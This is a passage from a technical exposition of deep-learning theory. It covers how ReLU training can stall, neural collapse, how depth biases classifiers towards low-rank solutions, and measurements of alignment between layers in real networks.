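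When both layers were trained from random weights, the runs that got stuck were those where the output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. The sign tends to persist because $\varphi=0$ for ReLU, so gradient flow conserves $v_i^2-\lVert w_i\rVert^2$ for each unit, and an output weight that starts larger in magnitude than the norm of its unit's input weights can never pass through zero. The problem becomes rare with more units, since the probability that all the output weights start with the same sign is 1/8 for four units and 0.2% for ten.

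The linear proof shows that one matrix $G$, which contains all the errors, must be zero at a local minimum. With ReLU, a unit's gradient contains only the errors on inputs that activate it, so errors on the remaining inputs can persist at a stationary point.

### Neural collapse

In 2020 Papyan and colleagues described a pattern in the last layers of trained classifiers, which they called neural collapse. The features (the last hidden layer's activations) of all images in a class gather at one point, and the points for the different classes are equally far apart, like the corners of a regular simplex.

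To explain neural collapse, theorists replace everything below the last few layers with one freely trainable feature vector per example. The features then act as a first weight matrix applied to whitened inputs, so the model is a deep linear network. With the squared loss, weight decay and classes of equal size, the formula from the section on weight decay applies. All modes of the target have the same strength, so the global minimum keeps either all of them or none. If it keeps them, examples of the same class share one feature vector, and the vectors of different classes are perpendicular and equally long. Subtracting their mean turns these class vectors into the vertices of a regular simplex.

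But depth changes the answer for the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers usually train on. Earlier work found that weight decay makes lower-rank solutions better than neural collapse in deep chains. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) show in *The Implicit Bias of Depth* that the same happens without weight decay. The loss then has no minimum and the weights grow forever, so only their direction matters. Gradient flow tends towards stationary directions of a margin problem. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and the best direction has the largest margin for a given total size of the weights.

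Low-rank layers pass on more of their size. If balanced layers of norm 1 have $r$ equal singular values, the product of $L$ of them has norm $r^{-(L-1)/2}$. Neural collapse with $K$ classes has rank $K-1$. For four classes we can compare it with the corners of a square, which have rank 2:

| Weight matrices, including the features | Margin under neural collapse | Margin with a square |
|---|---|---|
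| 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.177 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.088 |

The square has smaller angles between the classes, but its outputs are larger, and with four or more matrices the larger outputs matter more. Garrod and colleagues prove that neural collapse is not the best solution with four or more matrices and at least four classes, or with three matrices and at least six classes. It is still a local optimum, so training may end there. In the limit of infinite depth, among solutions with a certain symmetry, the best one places the classes at the corners of a regular polygon in a plane, even though no layer is narrow. This is a softmax code, the arrangement that a network with only two units in its last hidden layer would have to use.

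The path of training also matters. For special starting weights, Garrod and colleagues find a mode equation with the same exponent as in the linear network with squared loss, $2-2/L$. Larger modes grow relatively faster, which pulls a deep network away from neural collapse while its outputs are small. Very wide layers counteract this because, with random starting weights, all modes begin to grow at almost the same rate, and the network often reaches the size at which neural collapse is stable before the differences between modes become large.

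The nonlinear experiments, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, used ResNet-20, a convolutional network, followed by a head of fully connected ReLU layers. With the shallowest head, the matrix of average class scores had an effective rank of about 9, as neural collapse predicts for ten classes. Deeper heads lowered the rank, more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and wider heads generally raised it. Across 45 MNIST models, lower rank tended to go with worse results on new data.

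The linear chain fits these experiments fairly well, but it treats the features as free variables. A real network has to compute its features from the images, and weight decay acts on its weights rather than on the features. The chain also leaves out the shortcuts between layers that many practical networks have, which mean that the layers do not simply multiply. Garrod and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may be one reason why neural collapse is so common despite the advantage of low rank.

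### Alignment between layers

The formulas for the order and speed of learning assume that each layer's output directions match the next layer's input directions. Yunis measured this alignment in the VGG, UNet, LSTM and Transformer networks as the average overlap between one matrix's ten strongest output directions and the next matrix's corresponding input directions. The average is 1 for perfect alignment and about 0.035 for random directions in a layer of width 512.

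The networks started unaligned. A weak alignment of the strongest directions appeared soon after training began and then faded. The singular values still changed much as in linear networks, with large ones growing faster than small ones, and the effective rank of most matrices fell. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last barely changed the loss. So the bias towards low rank appears in practice, where alignment cannot be its cause.

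Ordinary starting weights explain part of this. The squared singular values of a wide square Gaussian matrix, scaled to preserve lengths, spread from 0 to 4, so neighbouring layers start far from balanced. A linear network would keep this imbalance unless it was trained with weight decay, but Yunis found tight alignment only in the Transformer with the strongest decay. Alignment also appeared between the Transformer's query and key matrices, which multiply each other with no nonlinearity between them.

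The results also depend on the data. In a fully connected network trained on the true labels, the middle layers had low rank and stayed aligned. When the same kind of network had to memorise random labels, the rank was higher, and the alignment appeared early and then vanished. VGG and the LSTM gave similar but weaker results.

With ReLU, the conservation law loses most of its content. Gradient flow still conserves the diagonal of $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}-W_lW_l^\top$, which compares the squared sizes of each unit's outgoing and incoming weights. The other entries change whenever one unit is active and another is not. In the running example this leaves four conserved numbers instead of six, and equal sizes do not make the layers align. The matrices

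$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

are balanced unit by unit, but the singular values are 1 and 1 for $W_1$ and $\sqrt2$ and 0 for $W_2$.
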